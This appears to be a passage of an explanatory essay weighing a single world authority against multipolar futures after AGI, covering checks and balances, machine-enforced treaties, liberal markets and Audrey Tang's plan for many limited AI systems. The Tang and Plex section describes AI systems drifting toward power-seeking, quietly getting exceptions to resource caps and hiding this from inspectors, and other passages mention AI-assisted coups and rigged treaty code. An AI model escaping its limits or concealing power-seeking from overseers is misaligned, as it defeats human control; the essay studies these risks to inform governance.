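Such a government's aims could become more rigid as its power grows. A group might at first want only to stay in office, and later try to make particular laws or values permanent. The whole world might also agree to a few modest rules that lead to stricter ones. Nobody would need a grand plan, and the last chance to change course might pass long before anyone had the technology to make a regime permanent. If MacAskill is right, a founder who promises to rule only until an emergency is over deserves as much suspicion as one who promises to rule forever.

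### Betting on an unknown ruler

Whether to take the risk depends partly on how bad a bad singleton would be. Suppose a good singleton is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0 and a multipolar world is worth 0.4. If p is the chance that the singleton turns out well, its expected value is p, so it is better than the multipolar world when p is above 40%. Now suppose a bad singleton is worth −1, because its people would be better off if they had never existed. The expected value becomes p − (1 − p), which exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 70%.

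In general, if a multipolar world is worth m and a bad singleton is worth b, the threshold is

p > (m − b) / (1 − b).

If a bad singleton were worth −10, the chance of a good one would have to be about 95%. A value of −10 is not absurd, since a singleton could fill many star systems with people and torture them. Caplan wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction.

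With his figures, the answer is sensitive to how bad we judge totalitarianism to be. If a single world state has a 25% chance of becoming totalitarian, and we generously count every other outcome as good, then p is 75%. The singleton is then the better bet if totalitarianism is worth −1 but not if it is worth less than −1.4, and nobody can measure the value of a future precisely enough to tell those two cases apart.

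In the example, every singleton is either wonderful or awful, but many would be dull, or good for most people and bad for some. The example also leaves out the risks of getting there. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force while others can still resist could be harmful and dangerous, and that trying to prevent one could sometimes be too.

A multipolar world might also become a bad singleton by itself. If the chance of that is 30%, and a bad singleton is worth −1, then staying multipolar is worth 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3, or about −0.02. Deliberately founding a singleton is then the better choice if its chance of being good is above 49%, rather than 70%. This is roughly Bostrom's reply to Caplan. It supports founding a singleton only if that singleton is more likely to be good than the one that would have formed anyway.

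Waiting also has value, because a multipolar world can still become a singleton later, while a bad singleton will rarely dissolve itself. Suppose a good singleton is worth 1 and a bad one −1. If founding one today has a 60% chance of a good result, it is worth 0.2. If waiting fifty years carried a 10% risk of a catastrophe worth 0, but careful study raised the chance of a good singleton to 80%, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is better than founding one now or never founding one.

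Finally, people disagree about which singletons would be good. Suppose ten equally strong groups each want to found one, and each values its own at 1 and any other at 0. If they all compete and one wins, each group's 10% chance of success gives the contest an expected value of 0.1. All ten should then prefer a multipolar world that they value at 0.4.

### Could anyone limit the ruler?

Defenders of a singleton usually have in mind one with limits on its power. The familiar limits are dividing power among several bodies, giving laws and offices an expiry date, protecting critics, and letting regions govern themselves in different ways.

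Dividing power makes abuses harder, but it also makes government somewhat less effective. Suppose a body that governs alone adopts 80% of the good measures that come before it and 10% of the bad ones. If three such bodies had to agree, and each judged independently, they would pass only 0.1% of the bad measures, but also only 51% of the good ones. Requiring agreement might be worthwhile for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as how to share out the stars, but it would be a poor way to respond to a plague.

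The bodies also have to keep up with whoever they are supposed to restrain. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said that checks and balances developed over centuries "to work at human speeds" and may not carry over to AI. For example, a court that takes six months to reach a verdict would probably be too slow to stop a president whose AI staff can carry out a coup in an afternoon.

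Expiry dates are meant to prevent mistakes from becoming permanent. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, an international project to build the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and after five years its members started to negotiate a permanent arrangement, which took effect four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were temporary. However, Intelsat's members were sovereign states that could refuse the next agreement, and the subjects of a singleton would have less bargaining power.

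Calendar expiry dates might not suit laws under a government run by AI systems. If the systems thought a hundred times as fast as people, a twenty-year law would last for the equivalent of two thousand years of human thinking. Forethought therefore suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead.

MacAskill would also like to use short terms to gain time for thought. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, he imagines a convention of all countries that has one month to write a constitution for a world with AGI. The delegates might decide they need longer, adopt a temporary constitution for a year, and keep renegotiating it until they are ready. A commenter, Jacob Watts, objected that this also describes a world gradually locking itself in, first for a month and then for a year. The arrangement remains a choice rather than a gradual lock-in if the countries renewing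 it can still leave, but if the people it put in power renew it, they are following the same path as MacAskill's world government that makes its ten-year term permanent.

Even a selfish ruler might want to protect critics. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan thinks totalitarian leaders make such mistakes partly because people are afraid to bring them bad news. A world government that frightened its advisers would be even worse off, since no foreign newspaper could report what they kept quiet. But Caplan adds that the ruling party may consider control worth a few more disasters. Forethought suggests building communication tools that even an AI censor would find hard to block. These might help people under a dictatorship today, but a singleton that controlled every computer could probably switch them off.

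Regional diversity would bring back some of the safeguards on Bostrom's list. Bostrom thinks a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within it, so that a stagnant region could learn from a successful one. Somin is only moderately hopeful that a constitution could keep such regions independent. In the United States, Canada and Australia, the central government has tended to gain power over time, especially during emergencies. Diversity protects better against honest mistakes than against malice. A well-meaning government that had chosen a bad school system would notice better ones in other regions and copy them, but a tyrant would abolish the regions.

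It is unclear who could enforce any of the four limits, because a singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy. If a court had an army strong enough to remove an unwilling ruler, the ruler would not be supreme. There would then be no singleton unless the court and the ruler were parts of one larger agency.

The best reply is that the limits could be built into the agency itself, so that no separate enforcer would be needed. For example, the robots that make up a singleton's army could be built to obey an order only if a parliament has approved it and a court has found it lawful. The system could then defeat any rival, but no person within it could command any part of it alone. The machine-enforced constitution that Forethought describes would work roughly this way. Its police systems would also watch for anyone trying to build soldiers that were not loyal to the constitution.

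The example of the president and her commanders helps explain why this might work. An army of identical machines is dangerous because no machine will refuse an order that the others obey, though this also means that they will all refuse if one does. Forethought proposes that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that a country should buy its military AI from several suppliers. If five suppliers each built part of an army, and each model had an independent 50% chance of refusing an illegal order, all five would obey only about 3% of the time.

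Such a design would move the problem to whoever wrote and interpreted the rules. If the ruler could amend the constitution, the robots would enforce the ruler's amendments. If nobody could amend it, any error its founders made would last as long as the machines did. A compromise would be to require most regions, and most of their people, to approve any change. That would prevent a sudden seizure of power, but it wouldn't stop a government from spending fifty years persuading people to vote their protections away.

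The limits would also have to be in place before the singleton forms. While several powers still exist, each can insist on reading the code, testing the robots and looking for hidden loyalties before it gives up its own army. Once they have all given up their armies, every inspector works for the singleton, and no outsider can check whether the limits are real.

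## Can the same limits be kept without a singleton?

Several powers with their own armies could keep inspecting one another, but they would also have to limit growth, weapons and expansion with no authority above them. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes three conditions, any of which could in principle stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack.

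Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming shows how this can happen. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so they outnumbered them and tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers. Nearly everyone ended up farming, though most people would probably not have chosen it. An evolutionary future could still turn out well, since the definition only concerns how the future comes about.

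If nothing but these three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

Someone who thinks each of these three conditions is 50% likely should give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5% chance. To get below 1%, they would have to be 99% sure of one condition, or think each about 78% likely even if the others failed. The bound assumes there is no fourth way to avoid that future. Assadi finds it hard to see one, but that doesn't prove there is none. People might lose interest in growth, for example. On the other hand, a condition has to last to prevent an evolutionary future. A world government that survived for a million years would cover less than a thousandth of the time the Earth may have left.

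### How rivals keep an agreement

In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey found a way to prevent overfishing without relying on the state. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved along by one every day, so everybody got a turn at the best places. If someone took the wrong spot, the fisher whose turn it was would probably find them there.

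Governments have sometimes agreed on shared limits without a singleton, as when they agreed to phase out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. But great powers can hide weapons more easily than a fisher can hide a boat. Assadi follows the political scientist James Fearon in treating war as a failure to bargain, so coordination would need to help states bargain successfully.

Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Both know that the stronger country has a 60% chance of winning all the land. Fighting is then worth 50 to the stronger country and 30 to the weaker one, so any peaceful division that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 is better for both.

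Secrets can prevent this bargain. If the stronger country thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it will demand at least 70. If the weaker one thinks its own chance is 60%, it will demand at least 50. The demands add up to 120, so they fight.

Proving that a claim is true may be dangerous. For example, the United States can't easily prove that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack without helping an enemy to plan one. Cryptographers have "zero-knowledge proofs", which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and future versions might help with such cases. Reliable lie detectors could show whether a leader was bluffing. But technology could also make deception easier, and Assadi thinks it would be a mistake to be confident about which effect will be stronger.

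Even without secrets, the countries may not trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose the stronger country accepts 60, and the extra land raises its chance of winning a later war to 80%. The weaker country could then expect only 10 from fighting, so the stronger country could demand nearly everything. The weaker country does better to fight now, while fighting is still worth 30.

Each country could deposit money that it would lose if it cheated. In the arms race between two countries described earlier, a deposit worth 2 points would work just as well as a fine of 2 points, without a world government. Software can already hold a deposit without a trusted bank, but it can't check what is inside a missile silo, so someone still has to decide whether a country has cheated.

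Rivals might also build machines together to enforce their agreement, which Bostrom and Shulman call "treaty bots". A 2015 programming contest showed how this could go wrong. Entrants had to write software for nuclear inspectors to check whether an object was similar enough to a real warhead. The code had to look sound to experts while letting a country pass off fakes. In the winning entry, a change in how much data the program compared allowed an object with very little nuclear material to pass, so a country could have dismantled fakes and kept its warheads. A stricter programming language might have prevented this trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what their shared program would do.

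Agreement may also get easier as people get richer. Suppose the value of a life is the logarithm of income, measured in multiples of subsistence. Someone considers a fight that would double their income if they won and kill them if they lost. At three times subsistence, the fight is worth it if the chance of winning is above 61%. At a hundred times subsistence, the person has more to lose, so the chance has to be above 87%. Assadi points out that this effect depends on a fact about human psychology that could change. Greater wealth would not restrain a power-maximiser that always wants more.

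People's values might also move closer together, though this is too uncertain for a treaty to rely on. A socialist and a conservative may disagree mostly about which policies work, and better evidence could reduce that disagreement. If there are moral facts that people can discover, or if most people would reach the same values after enough thought, disagreements about basic values might fade too.

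### Treaties that machines enforce

Forethought describes a stronger kind of agreement, which would use AGI to make promises hard to break. Two countries would agree on a treaty and train an AGI to understand and enforce it. Each country would build all its military and police machines to follow the treaty, and let the other check them. If a president later ordered an attack that the treaty forbade, the machines would not carry it out.

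This would solve the problem of the disputed land. The stronger country could take its 60, and the weaker one wouldn't need to fear losing the rest, because the stronger country's army would refuse to break the treaty. MacAskill thinks that both sides might want some treaties like this to avoid the losses from conflict, and that the treaties need not last forever.

The countries would need to be able to read a machine's aims from its inner workings. MacAskill thinks future research could make this possible in principle. Assadi is more doubtful because, if advanced AI resembles a larger version of today's systems, it may be no easier to read than a human brain.

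Undeclared robots are a separate difficulty, because inspectors cannot sample robots from a factory they have never heard of. If one declared robot in a hundred has a secret loyalty, and inspectors can always recognise it, they need to examine only 500 declared robots at random for a 99% chance of finding at least one. But to rule out a secret army, they would have to watch factories, computer chips and power supplies across both countries. This would bring back much of a singleton's surveillance, though each country's inspectors would still answer to their own government.

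### If defence wins

Strong defence would make many agreements unnecessary. Before ships could cross the open ocean reliably, the people of some remote islands could go on foraging without keeping up with other societies or signing treaties, because farmers couldn't reach them. Assadi suggests the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as a possible case.

Space might offer similar protection on a much larger scale. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach. Until then, distance alone will not keep everyone safe, and their safety will also depend on how many resources it takes to attack a settled star.

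History gives little guidance on whether defence will beat attack. Forethought's essay notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until new weapons overcame them. If invention eventually stops, any defensive advantage at that point could last. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence wins in space at about 80%, and so expected unrestrained power-maximisers to reduce the future's value by about 20%. These figures are guesses, but they suggest how valuable a good answer would be.

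The size of the defender's advantage matters too. Suppose a star system can hold out against an attacker with up to 100 times its resources. An empire of a thousand equally rich systems could still conquer its neighbours one at a time. To stop it, the neighbours would need an alliance, which would again rely on coordination.

Strong defence would also have costs:

- People would have to win a share of space before they could stop competing, and Assadi isn't sure they would give up enough present comfort to do so.
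- Whoever claimed the most territory at the start might keep it indefinitely, even if they got it unfairly.
- A ruler who tortured digital minds would be as safe from outside interference as a community of poets.
- Within each territory, fast-growing groups could still crowd out slower ones, so somebody would have to enforce limits there.

Some dangers might spread past any border a community could defend. Another comment on Carlsmith's talk mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a more stable state and the change spreads outwards, destroying everything it reaches. If a small group could trigger vacuum decay, every other community would need some way to police that group, even if each could defend its own star against ships.

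### Liberalism for the far future

In August 2026, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argued in *Liberalism Forever* that markets under democratic government are the best way to manage the far future. They think that people already have most of the institutions they need. They imagine countless settled planets that trade with one another. Some planets largely govern themselves, while many accept a few shared rules for peaceful relations. The more planets a level of government covers, the less it demands of each.

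Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but didn't foresee that liberal societies would respond with rising wages and welfare states created by voters. Nobody in 1850 could have predicted that a coal miner's descendants might operate ultrasound machines. They therefore go through the standard arguments for markets and democracy and ask whether AI, space settlement or a transformed economy would undermine each one.

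Goldstein and Salib respond to the worry that AI will do nearly all the work and leave humans with no income or influence. They expect voters to tax AI and share out the proceeds, because voters don't want to starve. People with money would remain customers, so the economy would keep making what they want. Some writers fear that a government living on AI taxes could ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do. Goldstein and Salib answer that those governments own the oil and need few people to sell it. If citizens owned the AI, the government would still need their taxes. Norway has a responsive government despite its great oil wealth.

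That answer works only while elections decide who rules. Goldstein and Salib say that if one company owned all the AI labour, voters could easily seize the company and share its wealth. But such a company might also control the machines the government would need to seize it. A ruler with a loyal robot army could take private AI firms without anyone's consent.

They accept that democracy would have to change if people could mass-produce AI voters. The law could deny a vote to an AI that only carries out its owner's wishes, since the owner would otherwise in effect vote twice. For AI systems with aims of their own, it could cap their share of the total vote, limit how many anyone creates, or require new ones to vary randomly in their political opinions. A constitution would have to protect these rules from ordinary majorities. So even the liberal order they defend may need limits on reproduction,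 as a singleton would.

Goldstein and Salib are less worried than MacAskill that whoever reaches space first will own everything there forever. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, and if they refuse, inventors look for substitutes. Goldstein and Salib would therefore give out clear, medium-sized property rights, even on a first-come basis, and rely on trade to reallocate them.

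MacAskill and Moorhouse have objected that some owners might have nothing to trade. If two groups each want as much matter as possible and don't mind waiting, any star that one gains is a loss to the other. Goldstein and Salib reply that the groups could still specialise. One might become expert at propulsion and the other at turning matter into computers, and both could get more from what they own by exchanging designs. That's a good reply for groups that value what the resources can produce, but it does less to show that the original shares would become fairer.

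The example of Standard Oil also has a weakness, because the liberal remedy for monopoly requires an authority that can overpower the monopolist. When the US Supreme Court ordered the company to split up in 1911, a government far stronger than the company could enforce the order. No court could break up a firm that held a thousand star systems nobody could successfully attack.

Goldstein and Salib's argument about economic change rests mainly on incentives. Suppose a leader has $1 million to spend in a country of 1,000 people. A dictator who needs ten supporters can give each of them $100,000. An elected leader who needs 501 can offer only about $2,000 each, so a $1 million bridge worth $5,000 to every resident wins more support than cash. Goldstein and Salib see no reason for this to change in a larger or richer economy. They also expect AI to make contracts cheaper to negotiate and enforce,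 which would help people settle disputes over pollution and other harms. People who expect to live for thousands of years would also have selfish reasons to care about the distant future.

They don't expect trade to end in a world of plenty, since even very rich people would prefer some things to others. They also dislike the proposal to pause for centuries of moral reflection. An economy growing 3% a year becomes about 370 times as large in 200 years, so they suspect a real pause would have to block growth. They add that liberal societies have already spent centuries debating what is good.

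### Is a century long enough?

Liberal societies have a short record, which is a reason for caution about this approach. Carlsmith calls the past century "a little underpowered" as a study of all possible political strategies.

A simple calculation supports him. A liberal order with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 5% chance of surviving for a century. By the usual statistical standard, a century of survival therefore barely rules out a 3% annual risk, and an order with that risk would probably fall within 25 years. An order with an even chance of lasting a million years would have an annual risk of about 7 in 10 million, and ruling out a risk that high would take a record of more than four million years.

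Goldstein and Salib cite the record, but they also explain why markets and elections work, and an explanation can hold in conditions that nobody has yet seen. The arithmetic in the bridge example would be the same on another planet, but other parts of the explanation depend on how people have lived so far. Citizens could strike because employers needed them, and soldiers could refuse to fire on crowds. Economists' proofs that markets are efficient also assume that people trade for what they want rather than take it.

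Goldstein and Salib also have a deeper disagreement with Carlsmith about what counts as success. They mostly measure welfare by how well people, or other agents, get what they prefer, so they reject his assumption that good futures need agents who care about good things. On their view, even selfish agents could live in a good world if they traded in well-governed markets. So could Carlsmith's machines that want only staples and paperclips, if their preferences count. Goldstein and Salib admit that anyone who thinks welfare consists of pleasure, art or friendship has more reason to fear that bad values will become permanent.

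Some critics think liberal societies would resist a singleton, because elections, courts and rights stop any one group from taking over. They also note that Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with total military and economic dominance, which has never existed. Voters who expect to win a future election would have little reason to give up that chance permanently. This is a strong reason to doubt that societies would agree to permanent limits, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a group with a decisive lead in technology could impose them without consent.

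When a questioner said that Carlsmith's conclusion sounded like liberal democracy, which limits competition in a few chosen places, Carlsmith agreed that he wasn't departing far from that. He wants the right mixture of freedom and control. A planet that rejected the shared ground rules would test any such mixture. Goldstein and Salib describe rules that "large swathes" of settled space accept, but they don't say what would stop the rest from building power-maximisers.

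### Many small guardians

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister from 2016 to 2024, wants to prevent takeover through the design of AI systems themselves. Tang's *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* borrows the idea of a kami from Japanese Shinto. A kami may be the spirit of a particular river or tree, and the river's spirit looks after the river and has no ambition to run the forest.

Tang proposes many AI systems that work in the same way, each serving one place or community. Engineers would cap each system's resources and give it an expiry date. Each would operate under a commitment not to expand and would need fresh democratic approval before taking on a new job. The systems would follow shared rules for dealing with one another, and a larger system would step in only when a smaller one couldn't solve a problem. Tang offers this as a direct alternative to a singleton.

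Taiwan's experience suggests that people can coordinate better than they often do. When fake investment adverts spread online, the government texted 200,000 people to ask for their views. Then 447 citizens discussed the problem in 44 online groups, with help from AI. More than 85% supported the final proposals, with agreement across party lines, and the legislature changed the law within months. This is encouraging evidence that people can agree on advertising rules, but it can't show that a superhuman AI would respect a limit.

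On 20 October 2025, Tang discussed that problem with an AI safety researcher known as Plex. In the published transcript, *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (Plex and Tang, 2025), Plex argues that limited systems don't stay limited. A capable agent can steer towards situations that give it even more power to steer, so in a mixture of strong and weak agents, the strong ones pull further ahead unless something stops them.

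Plex doesn't think simple rules would help humans for long. For example, a rule might require each spaceship run by a powerful AI to carry 100,000 conscious people. An AI competing for power would give those people whatever lives met the rule with the fewest resources, because anything better would use resources that its rivals were saving.

The same thing could happen inside a single AI. Plex thinks a system drifts towards seeking power in every respect that nothing holds fixed, and once called this kind of goal-seeking "a weed which grows in the cracks of any strong cognitive system". For example, a river guardian might obey its budget cap but gradually rely more on the programs within it that were best at getting exceptions to the cap.

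Both want a stable order that prevents terrible things and leaves people room to live as they choose. Both would also be glad if humanity could recognise that the next step in AI was unsafe and not take it. They differ on whether many limited systems can keep one another within bounds or whether, as Plex thinks, the whole order needs a fixed core of values backed by the power to punish anyone who defects.

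Tang hopes that companies will come to prefer limited AI because customers can steer it, and compares unlimited AI to Freon, which harmed the ozone layer. Tang says governments agreed to phase out such chemicals before good substitutes were ready, and the deadline pushed companies to develop them. Plex replies that the substitutes cost little, and that nobody has ever held back a technology as valuable as AI. If limited systems could do nearly everything that unlimited ones can, Tang's plan would require only a modest sacrifice. One commenter on Tang's talk thought this possible, because constantly retraining one enormous network might use more energy than running many specialised ones.

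Early detection also matters. One of a thousand equally powerful AI guardians might break its limits and double its power every month. The others could easily deal with it if they noticed within three months, when it would have at most eight times its original power. After ten months, it would be more powerful than all of them combined. Plex thinks that hiding such behaviour is much easier than detecting it, especially since an AI can break its limits only slightly. Inspectors could test this by having one team hide power-seeking in AI systems and another look for it.

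Researchers could also run groups of AI agents under caps for a long time and see whether the agents increasingly tried to escape the caps. If more capable agents tried no harder than weaker ones, that would support Tang's view. Tang mentioned a simulator with a scenario in which some agents try to turn everything into paperclips while others defend against them. Plex agreed that such experiments would be useful, but warned that a toy system may behave very differently from an AI that knows it can defeat its makers. Finding no increase in escape attempts wouldn't refute Plex, who thinks a sturdier world would only take longer to fail.

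Tang has conceded to another critic that unlimited systems would have the advantage where attack is easier than defence, and proposes developing technologies that favour defence. So the plan for many small guardians depends on at least one of Assadi's other conditions. By the end of the conversation, Plex still expected that a safe world with powerful AI would need a general theory of alignment, but considered Tang's work on coordination one of the most useful approaches available.

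### When does a treaty become a singleton?

Suppose every power signs a treaty limiting growth, weapons and the creation of minds, and machines that reliably enforce it make it impossible to break. The world would still have many governments, but it would also have an order that can defeat any challenge, which seems a lot like a singleton.

Assadi notes that the line between a confederation and a single state can be unclear. He isn't sure, for example, whether the American states under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, were one state or several. The Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, is similarly hard to classify. Many powerful AI "Minds" run it, but Plex counts it as a kind of singleton because if one Mind did something repulsive, the others would unite to stop it.

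Bostrom's definition gives a partial answer, since the agency at the top of a singleton need not be a ruler. A treaty that only banned nuclear weapons would leave too much undecided to count as a singleton, much like his rule about table manners. A treaty that enforced every limit a singleton might need would probably count, at least if its members or machines could decide new cases. If nobody could make decisions under it, "agency" would be a poor description, though people living under the treaty might not notice the difference.

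Part of the dispute about singletons is over what the word means. Someone who opposes a singleton but supports an unbreakable treaty on growth, weapons and new minds may be supporting a singleton under another name. Even if both arrangements are singletons, one may be better than the other, because they can differ in who can change the rules, who can leave, and how much damage a single failure can do.

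| Arrangement | Who can change the rules? | Who can leave? | What could one failure ruin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World government | The central government | Nobody, though people might move between regions | Everything, if the centre goes bad |
| Treaty enforced by machines | The members, if the treaty allows it | People might move between members, but no member can withdraw | Everything, if the machines share a flaw |
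| Many limited AI systems | Each community, within shared rules | People, and perhaps whole communities | Everything, if the others can't contain a rogue system |
| Strong defence | Each territory for itself | People whose rulers let them go | One territory, unless a weapon can get past every defence |

A rule is hard to change if everyone must approve the change. If a good amendment needed the consent of all 193 members of the United Nations, and each had an independent 95% chance of agreeing, it would pass about once in 20,000 attempts. With ten members, it would pass about 60% of the time. The Articles of Confederation required every state to approve an amendment, which blocked changes that most states wanted. Requiring only three-quarters of the members to agree would make correction easier, but members who voted against an amendment would have to obey it.

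Separate governments bound by a treaty against dangerous weapons can still protect a family's freedom to move to a country with better schools. This would be an advantage over a uniform world government, since a bad school system would lose people to a better one. But the treaty can't let member countries withdraw and build the weapons. Nobody could escape the rules that apply everywhere, including any that turned out to be mistakes.

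Whether ten governments are safer than one depends on how far the harm from a bad government can spread. Suppose any government has a 1% chance of going badly wrong in a given year. One world government then has a 1% chance of ruining everything. If there are ten separate governments and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 10%, so ten are about ten times as dangerous as one if a bad government can destroy everybody. If a bad government can harm only its own people, ten are far safer, because all ten would have to fail in the same year to ruin everything, and the chance of that is one in a hundred billion billion.

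This gives separate powers a reason to enforce a few rules jointly and leave other matters to each member. A weapon that could destroy every settled world would need a limit that no member could escape, but a bad tax system or an intolerant church would not. It is harder to say whether power-maximisers would need one, because whether one territory's mistake would stay within its borders depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which is still unsettled.
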